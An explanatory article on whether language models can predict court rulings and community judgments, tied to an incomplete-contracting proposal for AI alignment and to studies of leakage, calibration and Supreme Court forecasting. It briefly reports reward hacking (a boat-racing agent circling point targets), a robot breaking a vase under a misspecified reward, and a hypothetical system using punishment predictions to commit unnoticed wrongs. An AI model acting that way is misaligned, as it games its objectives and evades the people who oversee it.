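# How well language models predict court rulings and community judgments, and whether AI systems can rely on those predictions

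## Why would an AI system need to predict what a court or a community would decide?

Verdict prediction is the task of estimating, from a description of a case, what a court, jury or community would decide about it. Lawyers routinely do this for their clients, and researchers now test whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it too. The results matter for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because one proposal relies on such predictions. When its instructions don't cover a situation, the system would estimate what the relevant court or community would judge wrongful and avoid that, rather than fall back on a fixed list of values.

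A predicted verdict is an AI system's estimate of what a court or community would decide, as distinct from the actual decision. Institutional deference means letting an institution's verdict, instead of one's own values, determine what one may do. Whether an AI system could defer in this way depends heavily on how good its predictions are, which is an empirical question. The argument for wanting it to defer comes from the economics of contracts.

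### Gaps in contracts and gaps in rewards

Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The textbook solution to their differing interests is a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible circumstance. Real contracts almost never do this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The promise states no exceptions, but the parties surely did not mean that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

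Some gaps in a contract arise because nobody thought of the situation, or thinking of it and drafting a clause would have cost more than the clause was worth. Others concern facts that no court could verify. Parties also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more, or expect a judge with better information to fill the gap later.

Designers of AI systems face much the same difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a designer trains a system by trial and error using a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to go in circles around the targets that earned points without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for contractual gaps to reasons for faulty rewards nearly one for one. Designers cannot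 foresee every side effect, engineering time costs money, and no known learning method can capture some goals. They admit that the match is loosest for gaps that parties leave as a bargaining tactic, because a designer does not bargain with a system over its reward. Their conclusion that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" depends only on the premise that nobody can list every situation in advance.

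Adding terms to an AI system's reward sometimes helps, but some good behavior is hard to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong incentives for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the part that nobody can measure, so a school may do better to pay teachers a flat salary than to pay them by test scores. Similarly, a designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but can hardly reward it for making room for other drivers, so a stronger reward for speed may lead the car to make less room for them.

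### The robot and the vase

The central example in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield is a robot that carries boxes across a room, which they take from a 2016 catalogue of AI accidents by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The robot learns its route in an empty room and receives a reward for each box it carries. After deployment, a vase of water appears on the route. The robot drives straight through it because the reward function has no term for vases, so knocking one over doesn't reduce the reward.

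Now suppose the owner hires a woman on the same terms, a fixed sum per box with no clause about vases. She walks around the vase. Her contract also includes implied terms, which are duties that the parties never wrote down but that courts and custom read into their agreement. If she breaks the vase, the owner may charge her for it or fire her, other employers may hear of it, and she may feel ashamed. The implied terms also protect her. If the owner locks her out of the building, she can expect that nobody will hold her to finishing the job.

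The proposal describes this as common sense "about what actions society will sanction", where to sanction means to punish. The worker avoids the vase if she concludes that her community would penalise breaking it, and otherwise carries on. The proposal depends on this interpretation of her behaviour, and variations on the example are the best support for it. In one, the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients and nobody cares about the vase. In another, the vase is sacred, and the patients themselves believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. A rule such as "never break a vase", or the more general "change as little as possible", gives the wrong answer in at least one of these cases, while a worker who can predict how the people around her would react has a chance of choosing correctly in each.

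Unlike the worker, the robot has no wages or reputation to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that external penalties transfer poorly to machines, so they look to internal ones. People feel guilt and shame even at an imagined accusation, which Adam Smith described as viewing one's own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator". The machine equivalent would be a loss that the designer attaches to any action the system predicts a community would judge wrongful. All of this is conjecture, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge. They argue from examples, which establish that a gap exists and that people fill it well, but not that a machine could.

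### Why not install the right values directly?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that finding out what a community values and building that into an AI system instead is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms vary between groups and depend on context in ways that nobody can write out. In *Alignment is social* (2025), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argues that a person dropped into any human community could work out its norms by watching, without being given a list. Her example of a list going wrong is an image generator whose instructions ruled out drawing only white men, and which then produced absurd pictures of German soldiers of 1943. A human illustrator would have had a reason for such a picture, or would have asked the client what it was for.

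The proposal also differs from training on individual preferences, which is how developers shape most current models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Adding up individual preferences need not reveal a norm, which is a durable pattern in a group. For example, every guest at a formal dinner may be hungry and want to start eating, yet they may all frown at a guest who does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that many preferences are themselves products of norms, because people decide which action they prefer partly by working out how others would respond to it.

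An audience member at Hadfield's talk objected that each person already carries a model of the shared norms, which an AI system could learn by training on that person's answers. Hadfield agreed that people carry such a model, but replied that norms keep changing, as they did with masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a system that has learned last year's norms still needs some way to detect the present ones. Her reply concedes much of the objection, because a system trained once might work well for years where norms change slowly. Researchers can measure how much accuracy it loses where they change faster.

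### How a group settles what is wrongful

It is unclear what "the community would sanction it" means when members of the community disagree. Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast have a theory of how disagreement and order coexist. It centres on third-party punishment, in which people other than the victim punish the wrongdoer, for instance by refusing to trade with him.

Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, build the theory on a model with two buyers and one seller. In every period each buyer pays a price $P$ for a good that costs the seller $c$ to deliver properly, and now and then the seller gets a chance to save $c$ by delivering badly. Everyone sees what he delivered. But each buyer judges it by a private standard that nobody else can reconstruct, and her only weapon is to stop buying for one period. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, the value today of one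 unit of money next period. The threat of losing one buyer deters the seller only if

$$c < \frac{\delta}{1+\delta}P,$$

while the threat of losing both deters him if

$$c < \frac{2\delta}{1+2\delta}P.$$

With a price of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, these limits are about 47 and 64. A joint boycott will therefore deter a seller who can save 55 by cheating, but a single boycott won't.

So the buyers must boycott together, over the same acts, but in the model they cannot confer. They need a public source of labels that sorts acts into wrongful and not wrongful. Such a source is a normative institution, a body or shared practice that settles for a group which acts are wrongful. Hadfield and Weingast call it a classification institution and compare it to a spam filter, which sorts email into two categories. Their examples include the elders of a village, the Dutch merchants' guild, the Archbishop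 of Hamburg and the United States Supreme Court. The model does not require any of these to have a police force. The labels emerge from talk and habit unless an identifiable body deliberately chooses them, as happens in a distinctively legal order.

A buyer punishes a wrong against the other buyer because her boycott is a signal. If she stays out, everyone infers that the scheme no longer serves her, the threat of joint boycotts collapses, and she loses her own protection along with it. What is perhaps surprising is how little she has to agree with the institution. Let $V$ be the value of the good to her, $\lambda$ the chance in each period that the seller can cheat her, and $r$ the share of the wrongs she sees that the institution also labels wrongful. She will join a boycott that the other buyer has begun if

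$$r \ge \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left[\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}-\frac{P}{\lambda V}\right].$$

With the earlier numbers, a good worth 150 to her, and a seller who has a chance to cheat her in one period out of ten, the threshold is about 0.26. The buyer who starts the boycott has to keep it up for longer, so she needs more agreement, about 0.55 even if she is certain that the other will follow. These inputs are only illustrative, but the example shows how people can have good reason to uphold an institution that, in their own judgment, misses many wrongs.

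Prediction is necessary because no institution can publish an answer to every case in advance. A buyer deciding whether the scheme is worth supporting has to estimate, from current rules and past rulings, how it would label situations that have not come up yet. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) adds a stricter requirement that she also be confident that the other buyer and the seller make the same prediction and expect her to make it. The scheme therefore tolerates much less noise than a single person's appetite for risk would suggest. If that carries over to AI systems, a good average score is not quite enough, because a system could be right fairly often and still err on cases where everyone else finds the answer obvious.

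The same requirement explains why Hadfield and Weingast expect a stable normative institution to be public, clear, consistent over time, general in its terms and neutral between people. These features let strangers predict its decisions, and would also give an AI system reading the same materials its best chance of doing so.

The International Center for Law & Economics, in its summary of *What is Law?*, describes the model's aim as an existence proof and not an empirical prediction, which seems right. The model shows that order can rest on shared labels and voluntary punishment, but not how often real order does. The institution in the model has to serve only the people whose help in punishing is essential. Hadfield and Weingast note that if two members of an elite can deter the seller by themselves, the institution need not serve a peasant's interests at all. The accuracy of an AI system's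 prediction would therefore be a doubtful reason to act on such an institution's verdict.

### What an AI system would have to do

An AI agent, as the term is now used, is a system that carries out a long task without a person approving each step. To do what the worker does, it would have to predict how the relevant institution would classify an act. It would also have to predict whether anyone would punish the act, through a court or through lost business and a damaged reputation, since many acts that count as wrongful go unpunished. It would then have to adjust its behaviour to fit both predictions.

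Hadfield especially emphasizes punishment, which she thinks most models of norms neglect because they include only who complies. In August 2025 her laboratory was testing whether an AI agent that joins an established group is better at finding the rules in force when prompted to pay attention to what the others punish. The tests include "silly rules", whose content is arbitrary, so an agent can't deduce them from what would be good for the group.

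Normative competence is the ability to read a group's changing norms and predict what it will classify as wrongful and punish. Normative compliance is acting in accordance with those norms. A system can be competent without being compliant. If it predicted punishment perfectly and aimed only to avoid it, it could use its predictions to find wrongs that nobody would notice. It therefore matters that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attach the machine's loss to the prediction that a community would judge the act wrongful, rather than to the chance of getting caught.

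The systems that might have this competence today are language models, neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. They answer questions by making such predictions repeatedly. The text includes court opinions, statutes, advice columns and many arguments about who behaved badly. A network can absorb from it the kind of intuitive knowledge that, as LaCroix and Bengio (2020) argue in *Learning from Learning Machines*, people have but cannot reduce to a short list of rules. Their evidence came from successes such as image recognition and machine translation, so it gave a reason to investigate whether networks can learn norms but did not show that they can.

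The proposal's supporters do not claim that prediction can always succeed. The law has gaps, and nobody can always determine in advance how an institution will classify an act. When the worker cannot tell what her community would think, she can consult a lawyer, and a court can ultimately decide. Hadfield wants equivalents for machines, such as services that classify acts on request and juries of ordinary citizens whose judgments are used to train AI systems. A system with access to these would need to recognise when its prediction is too unreliable to use, which is a separate skill from predicting well.

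### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The phrase "what the community would sanction" combines several things that researchers test separately. Suppose the worker breaks the vase while rushing medical equipment to an ambulance, and the vase's owner sues her.

A prediction of what a court will decide is correct if it matches the judge's actual ruling, even if the judge makes a mistake or a lawyer misses a deadline.

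Applying the law means working out what a rule or standard requires on the facts of a case. Courts sometimes get this wrong, so a model could apply the law well and still predict rulings poorly. It could also predict rulings well without being good at applying the law, for example by learning which judges tend to side with owners. In Hadfield and Weingast's ideal institution, rulings stay close to what the law requires because they follow from materials that everyone can already read. Real courts vary in how closely their rulings match what the law requires.

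Evidence of what people approve of comes from surveys rather than court judgments. Most of the worker's neighbours might think she did the right thing even if the court makes her pay for the vase. The buyers in the boycott model show that an institution can survive such disagreement.

Another question is what the model will do. A language model may answer all of the other questions correctly when a researcher asks them, and still break the vase when it is an agent moving boxes to a deadline.

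## What makes a test of verdict prediction informative?

Published accuracy figures for computer predictions of court rulings range from 56% to 99%. Much of that spread comes from what researchers gave their models to read. The models near the top of the range read text from the judgment itself, which nobody has before the court rules.

### Three tasks under one name

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, distinguish three tasks that researchers had all called prediction. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in a judgment that states it. Outcome-based categorisation means sorting decided cases by result, using the judgment with the verdict removed. Outcome forecasting means estimating the result from documents that existed before the court decided. Only forecasting resembles what a lawyer does for a client. An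 AI system that uses predictions to avoid wrongdoing has a harder task than the lawyer, because it must make its estimate before anyone has filed a complaint.

Part of the confusion is that in machine learning, a model "predicts" a label whenever it outputs one, even if the event happened years ago. But Medvedeva and McBride (2023) argue in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that the problem is more than terminology, since a lawyer who wants the outcome of a decided case can read the decision. They reviewed 171 papers from the previous ten years that claimed to predict court decisions and found only 12 that clearly used data suitable for forecasting. Accuracy in those 12 ranged from 56% to 79%.

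Categorisation can be useful for studying which facts go with which outcomes. It is less useful as evidence about forecasting because of leakage, which is information in the test input that someone wrote after, or because of, the outcome. Researchers usually remove obvious leaks, such as a sentence announcing that a claim "succeeds". The section of a judgment that sets out the facts is a harder problem, because it is partly a product of the verdict. Before a ruling, the two sides give rival accounts, and witnesses may change their stories at the hearing. The judge then decides whom to believe and leaves out whatever doesn't bear on the legal rule she thinks applies.

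Medvedeva and McBride also describe systems that ask the user questions about the case, including some that only a judge has the authority to settle. A user who answers those questions supplies part of the verdict without noticing.

### The Strasbourg cases

The best-known early result has this weakness. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) collected 584 judgments from the court, which hears complaints against European states. The complaints concerned torture and degrading treatment, unfair trials, or interference with private life. In half of the cases, the court found that the state had violated the applicant's rights, so a guesser would have been right 50% of the time. The model was a simple classifier that gave a weight to each common word, short phrase and cluster of related phrases, then added up the weights.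 It was right in 79% of cases on average.

The model's most useful input was the section on the circumstances of the case, which the court had written itself. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts and less to legal rules. But the same pattern would appear if the court had described the facts to suit its conclusion, because the description would then leak the verdict. The researchers acknowledged this possibility and gave reasons to think it limited. The Strasbourg court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established, it has to appear neutral, and the parties seldom dispute its summary. The researchers had no access to the original applications, so they used the published text, which they called a "(sometimes crude) proxy" for them.

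Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) tested the proxy in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*. When the Strasbourg court takes an application seriously, it sends the government concerned a summary of the applicant's story with a list of questions, and it publishes this document, often years before the judgment. The researchers trained the same three types of model twice on the same cases, once using the facts from the final judgments and once using the earlier documents. For each row below, they trained the models on cases that the court had decided before that row's year.

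| Year of judgment | Share of cases with a violation | Best accuracy from the judgment's facts | Best accuracy from the earlier document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| 2019 | 58% | 92% | 67% |
| 2020 | 67% | 62% | 65% |

In 2018 and 2019, the models scored at least about 20 percentage points lower when they had to forecast, and tests on 2016 and 2017 show a similar drop. The year 2020 is an anomaly because the score for predictions made from the judgments fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length, vocabulary and national origin of the cases but did not find the cause.

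Trimming the judgments to the length of the earlier documents barely changed the scores of the one model that read whole texts, so length does not explain the usual gap. Some of the gap may arise because the earlier documents contain only the applicant's version, which leaves a forecaster without the government's reply as well as the court's hindsight. The comparison therefore overstates the effect of leakage. The lower score is still the relevant one for anyone who needs a forecast, because neither the reply nor the hindsight is available at that stage.

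### What the employment tribunal models learned

Most courts publish nothing comparable from before the ruling. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) examined how informative a test can be when only the judgments are available. The study used 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. It divided them into 33,158 claims, since a single judgment may uphold a claim for unpaid wages and reject one for discrimination. Claimants won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%. The rest had other outcomes, such as an order for more evidence.

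For each claim, the models read a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 words or word fragments. Language models had extracted both from the judgment. The instructions for the summaries were meant to keep the outcome out, but did not always work. Two doctoral students in employment law read the 1,128 claims that Watson and colleagues had set aside for testing, and in 289 of them at least one student found that the text revealed the outcome.

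The study reports macro-F1, a score that differs from accuracy. For each possible outcome, let $P$ be the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right, and $R$ the share of the actual instances that it found. The F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the outcomes, so that rare outcomes count as much as common ones. Someone who always answered "loss" would be right on about 49% of the claims but have a macro-F1 of only about 22 out of 100. The best model in the study scored 62.3. The doctoral students, working from the same short texts, scored about 51. DeepSeek, a general-purpose language model, scored 47 when asked directly and 54 after seeing five solved examples.

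Nearly all the trained classifiers did better on claims where the students had noticed a leak of the result, which makes a model's 11-point lead over specialists less impressive. The one exception read only single words, so it could not recognise a phrase like "was unfairly dismissed". The best model used three-word phrases, and Watson and colleagues had DeepSeek check all 5,000 for any that might disclose the result. DeepSeek flagged 200, including "claimant failed to", "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend". The best model gave unusually large weights to many of these, with "claimant failed to" pointing towards a loss and "unauthorised deduction from" towards a win.

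They then removed phrases in different ways:

| What the model could use | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| All phrases in training, no flagged phrases in the test | 60.85 |
| No flagged phrases in training or in the test | 61.62 |

The flagged phrases alone are almost enough for the model to get its full score, yet removing them barely lowers the score. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use shortcuts when they are available but still find a genuine legal signal without them.

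The second half of that conclusion is less secure than the first. If 4% of the phrases carry most of the information and the other 96% carry it too, the rest may contain real legal facts or leaks that the search missed. The search was imprecise. When a law professor and a doctoral candidate independently judged 30 of the phrases, they agreed with each other on 73%, while DeepSeek agreed with the professor on only 53%. The phrase "unauthorised deduction from" is nearly the name of a standard type of wage claim, which a worker could write on the form before any hearing. Deleting phrases also can't restore facts that the judge chose to leave out. The score of 61.62 is best understood as a measure of how well the model categorises cases with the most obvious giveaways removed. It doesn't measure how well the same model would forecast from a worker's claim form and the employer's response, which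 researchers mostly cannot obtain.

### When the model has already read the verdict

Tests of language models can also suffer from contamination, which is the presence of the test cases or their answers in a model's training data. Courts publish their judgments and newspapers report them, so the web text used to train a model may include the outcome of a case even if the researcher's description doesn't reveal it.

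*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model that was asked to forecast a US federal appeals court's ruling in a case called Hargress, as of about two weeks before the decision. The court upheld an administrative judge's decision in January 2018. Under one method, the model gave the wrong outcome a probability of zero, and its reasons included the statement that the court had decided the case on January 11, 2018. A method that blocked later court records gave that outcome 15%, a fairer estimate based on the case's procedural history. Such recall was the exception in legal cases, where forecasts relied less on later information, on average, than forecasts for the other kinds of question in the study, because the models mostly used old precedents.

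Asking a model to forget what it knows is unreliable. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, in which models recalled economic statistics even after being told to respect a historical cut-off. Using cases that the court decided after the model's training data ends is safer, but it requires a test set with dates, and a new one for each new model.

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on cases from before and after its training cutoff, but *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains why the raw difference can mislead. A model may do worse on recent cases because it has no remembered answers to draw on, or because its legitimate knowledge of the law is out of date. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), which tests models on records from several countries' courts, made this comparison and found no sign of higher accuracy on decisions the models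 could have seen. That is mildly reassuring, but only two of its models had published training cutoffs early enough for every 2025 decision to be new to them.

Another option is to train models on text that stops at a chosen year, so that cases decided after that year can serve as fair tests. *Reading or Remembering?* describes DatedGPT, a family of twelve such models whose training data end in successive years from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. That is tiny by current standards, so their scores would be weak evidence of what the strongest systems can do.

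Dates matter for older kinds of model as well. If a researcher divides cases into training and test sets at random, the model learns from rulings made after the ones it has to predict, which no forecaster can do. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) divides 428,000 Ukrainian decisions into three periods, trains models on one period and tests them on another. Models first trained on Swiss cases still lost accuracy when tested on a different period.

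A model with access to a search engine can find the answer even if its training data don't contain it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows how later knowledge can get past date filters. In one example, a search restricted to an earlier period returned an article on the mechanics of the US Electoral College, which was relevant to the question only because of the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The choice of questions can also give away answers. If a researcher takes last year's lawsuits and keeps only those that have ended by now, quick settlements and early dismissals will be overrepresented, and a model could exploit that without understanding any of the disputes. *Pitfalls* recommends keeping only questions for which every possible answer could already be checked.

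Medvedeva and McBride favour the simplest design, in which researchers record predictions for pending cases and wait for the rulings. This is slow, and the model may be out of date by the time the results arrive, but it avoids both leaked facts and remembered verdicts.

### Accuracy compared with what?

Even a clean forecast needs to be compared with the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs overall. Always guessing the most common outcome gives an accuracy equal to that outcome's base rate. If an appeals court reverses the lower court in 70 of 100 cases, someone who predicts reversal every time is right 70% of the time without knowing anything about any case. A model with 75% accuracy gains 5 of the 30 percentage points between that guesser and perfect accuracy, or one sixth of the possible improvement.

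Real court rulings can be this lopsided. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, assembled 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. The child went to the mother in 67.3% of them, so a program that always predicted "mother" would be 67.3% accurate.

The Strasbourg forecasts look weaker by this measure. In 2018 and 2019 the best model closed about a fifth of the gap. In 2020 the court found a violation in 342 of 509 cases, so always guessing "violation" would have scored 67%, and all three models did worse. However, Medvedeva and colleagues had trained the models on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so the training did not teach them to favour the more common result.

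Base rates also depend on the stage of the case, so an accuracy figure from one stage can't be carried over to another. Aletras and colleagues selected their 584 cases so that half were violations. In 2015 the Strasbourg court delivered 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications. Someone who predicted for each new application that it would never get a judgment on the merits would have been right well over nine times in ten.

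### Being right and knowing when

Accuracy treats a hesitant answer and a certain one alike. The Brier score takes confidence into account. For each of $N$ cases, let $p_i$ be the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared error,

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2,$$

so lower is better and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who says 0.7 for every one of the 100 appeals loses $0.3^2=0.09$ on each of the 70 reversals and $0.7^2=0.49$ on each of the other 30. Her average is 0.21.

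Two forecasters who both pick the right side in 75 of the 100 cases can have different Brier scores. If one says each time that she is 75% sure, her score is about 0.19. If the other says each time that he is 95% sure, his is about 0.23. He does worse than the woman who repeats 0.7 without reading the files, because each of his 25 mistakes scores about 0.9.

The first of the two is well calibrated, meaning that her stated confidence matches the observed frequency. For example, events to which she gives a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time. Calibration is not enough, however, because the constant forecast of 0.7 is also perfectly calibrated, even though it gives every appeal the same probability.

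Suppose instead that a forecaster gives 0.9 to half of the cases and 0.5 to the other half, and is calibrated in both groups. Her Brier score is 0.17, the best so far. Yet if she has to name a winner in every case, she will be right in 45 of the first 50 and about 25 of the second 50, which is 70% and no better than the base rate. Judged by accuracy alone, she would look useless. But a system could act on her forecasts for the first group and ask a lawyer about the second, as the proposal for filling gaps by prediction requires.

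### Nine votes in one case

The number of predictions in a test can make it look more decisive than it is. If a model scores 75% on 100 separate cases, chance could easily have moved the score by 8 points in either direction. A base rate of 70% is within that range, so the model may have no skill.

Researchers who study the US Supreme Court can make the sample look larger by predicting the vote of each of its nine justices. A hundred cases then yield 900 votes, and the usual formula shrinks the margin of error to about 3 points. That margin is correct only if success on one vote is unrelated to success on the others, but the justices hear the same arguments on the same facts and often agree. If the court rules unanimously for a side that the model predicted would lose, the model may get all nine votes wrong through one mistake.

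A standard approximation shows how much this matters. Let $m$ be the number of votes in each case and $\rho$ the correlation between the model's successes on votes in the same case. Then $n$ votes are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 900 votes are worth 180, and with a correlation of 1 they are worth 100, the number of cases. The remedy is to compute the margin of error with the case as the unit.

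The same caution applies wherever one dispute produces several predictions. Zambrano's 18,937 custody rulings come from 10,306 cases because siblings each receive a ruling, and siblings presumably often go to the same parent. In the employment tribunal data, the average judgment contains 2.5 claims. Watson and colleagues put all the claims from a judgment in either the training set or the test set. This prevents a model from learning the answer to a test claim from another claim in the same judgment, but the test claims still aren't independent. Even if they were, a score near 60% on 1,128 claims would have a margin of error of roughly 3 points. Testing each version of the model on the same claims cancels some of that noise. Still, removing the flagged phrases from the test lowered the score by only 1.4 points, which is weak evidence that the model depended on them. The much larger score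 from those phrases alone is a firmer result.

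## How well do language models forecast the US Supreme Court?

Forecasts of the US Supreme Court are hard to test because the court hears few cases and usually reverses the lower court. It hears about 60 argued cases a term. It chooses those cases itself, and seldom takes one just to confirm that the lower court was right. The most detailed test so far covers 56 cases from the term that began in October 2024. The court reversed the lower court in 41 of them, so a forecaster who always answered "reverse" would have been right in 73% of the cases. A language model trained for the task was right in 82%, or five more cases.

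### Before language models

FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which players predict the court's rulings, has provided a human benchmark since 2009. Its founder, the law professor Josh Blackman, recalls in the Volokh Conspiracy blog post *Justice Alito* (2026) that the best players got up to 85% of cases right. The league's pooled forecast, which combines everyone's predictions, was right in 81% of cases in the 2021 term, 75% in 2022 and 83% in 2023, according to the same blog's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, Back-to-Back Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS*. The court decides so few cases a year that chance alone could explain these differences.

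Statistical models once seemed able to compete with legal experts. Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared a simple algorithm's predictions for the 2002 term with those of 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers. The algorithm used six facts about each case, including the area of law, the kind of party on each side and whether the lower court's ruling leaned liberal or conservative. It predicted the winner in 75% of cases, against 59% for individual experts and 66% for the majority vote of the experts on each case. The algorithm and the experts did about equally well at predicting individual justices' votes, getting 67% to 68% right. But the experts had to answer before oral argument, the public hearing where the justices question each side's lawyers.

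In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) tried to predict nearly two centuries of the court's decisions. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees, and trained it for each term only on earlier ones. It got 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of justices' votes right. Over the most recent hundred years, however, it beat a simple guessing rule by only about 5%. That rule was harder to beat because they had fitted it to the same years they tested it on. So a much simpler method could achieve most of the model's accuracy.

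Blackman now runs the league mostly as a novelty. He thinks AI has "completely obliterated" the earlier work, because anyone can ask an AI agent for a forecast far more accurate than the old algorithm could produce after hours of preparation. He gives no figures, and the published tests favor AI less clearly.

### A model trained on the current justices

The most detailed of those tests is in *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026). Stiglitz further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on the court's cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms and kept the 2024 term for the test. The whole collection contained about a thousand decisions and nine thousand votes.

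The trained model worked only from a summary of each case. Other language models produced the summary by extracting the features that seemed relevant from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. These included what was legally at stake, how often each justice questioned each side, how friendly the questions were, and who interrupted whom. The trained model then estimated the probability that a given justice would vote to reverse.

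The justices' votes are not independent, so a forecast for the case requires more than their nine separate probabilities. If each justice has a 60% chance of voting to reverse, the chance of a majority for reversal is about 73% if they decide independently, but only 60% if they always vote together. Stiglitz simulated each case 10,000 times, with a shared random influence on all the votes, and used the share of simulations that ended in reversal as the forecast.

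He also ran two of the older algorithms on the 2024 term, with some adjustments.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger's algorithm | 68% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues, using only what is known at oral argument | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz, without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Stiglitz, full model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |

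Neither of the older algorithms predicted winners better than the one-word rule. The random forest reached 75% with its full set of inputs, but those include the timing of the decision, which is unknown when the argument ends.

### How much can 56 cases establish?

The model predicted 46 of 56 cases correctly, or 82%. The 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the model's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 92%. That range includes both the crowd's 76% and the guesser's 73%.

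The model and the always-reverse rule faced the same cases, so it is fairer to compare them case by case. Stiglitz's figures imply that the model predicted "affirm" nine times and was right seven times. In the other 47 cases it gave the same answer as the rule, so its whole advantage comes from those nine. If the two methods were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time. The result suggests that the model is better than the rule, but is far from proving it.

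The model's lead over the crowd is even smaller. In a breakdown that covers 54 of the cases, the two have identical accuracy on unanimous, 6–3 and 5–4 decisions. The model is one case ahead among the ten 7–2 decisions and one ahead among the three 8–1 decisions. But the crowd had more information, because players could read commentary and revise their predictions until shortly before the ruling, while the model's predictions were fixed as soon as the argument ended.

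The crowd was better at votes and worse at winners, which is possible because a single vote can decide a case. A forecaster who expects a 5–4 reversal and is wrong about one justice in the majority gets eight of nine votes right but names the wrong winner. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) makes the same point about models built on oral argument, which can get most votes right and miss the pivotal ones.

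Counting votes instead of cases reduces the margin of error only slightly. With a correlation of 0.5 between votes in the same case, the test's 501 votes give only about as much information as 100 independent votes. The margin of error is then near 9 points, about the same as the model's lead over always guessing "reverse". Reducing the margin for case outcomes to 3 points would take around 680 cases, or twelve terms, and the court's membership would probably change in that time.

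### Does the model know when it is right?

The results on calibration are more encouraging. The model's stated probabilities for votes differed from the observed frequencies by about 6 points on average. Its Brier score was 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. Stiglitz compares the vote score with a weak baseline, the 0.35 that a forecaster would get by calling every vote a certain reversal. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65% chance of reversal, matching the base rate, would score about 0.23, and the equivalent for cases is about 0.20. The model beats these scores too, but by much less.

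The model was right in every case where it was at least 75% confident. The spread of its probabilities suggests that there were about 14 such cases, roughly a quarter of the total. A model with a true accuracy of around 80% could also get all 14 right, so such forecasts can still be wrong. But nearly all of them must have been for reversal, and the chance that 14 cases picked at random from that term would all be reversals is less than 1%. The perfect record is therefore better evidence of skill than the overall accuracy, unless Stiglitz chose the 75% threshold after seeing the results.

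### The justices' questions

Stiglitz also trained a version of the model without any information from oral argument. Its accuracy was 70% on votes, compared with 74% for the full model, and 71% on cases, compared with 82%. It got 40 of the 56 cases right, one fewer than always guessing "reverse" would have. It correctly predicted only three of the 15 affirmances, while the full model predicted seven.

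Much of the full model's success therefore depended on how the justices reacted to the case in public. People noticed long before language models that these reactions help predict rulings. Shortly after he joined the court, Chief Justice John Roberts counted the questions in 28 cases, which requires no legal knowledge, and found that the side that got more questions lost 86% of the time.

The hearing improved predictions more for some justices than for others. It raised accuracy by ten points or more for Sonia Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch, whose vote the model predicted correctly only around 55% of the time without it. It made little difference for Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas, Amy Coney Barrett and Brett Kavanaugh, or slightly lowered accuracy. Stiglitz suggests that some justices reveal more through their questions, and that others, Gorsuch in particular, may have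 legal views too complex for the model to work out from the case file alone.

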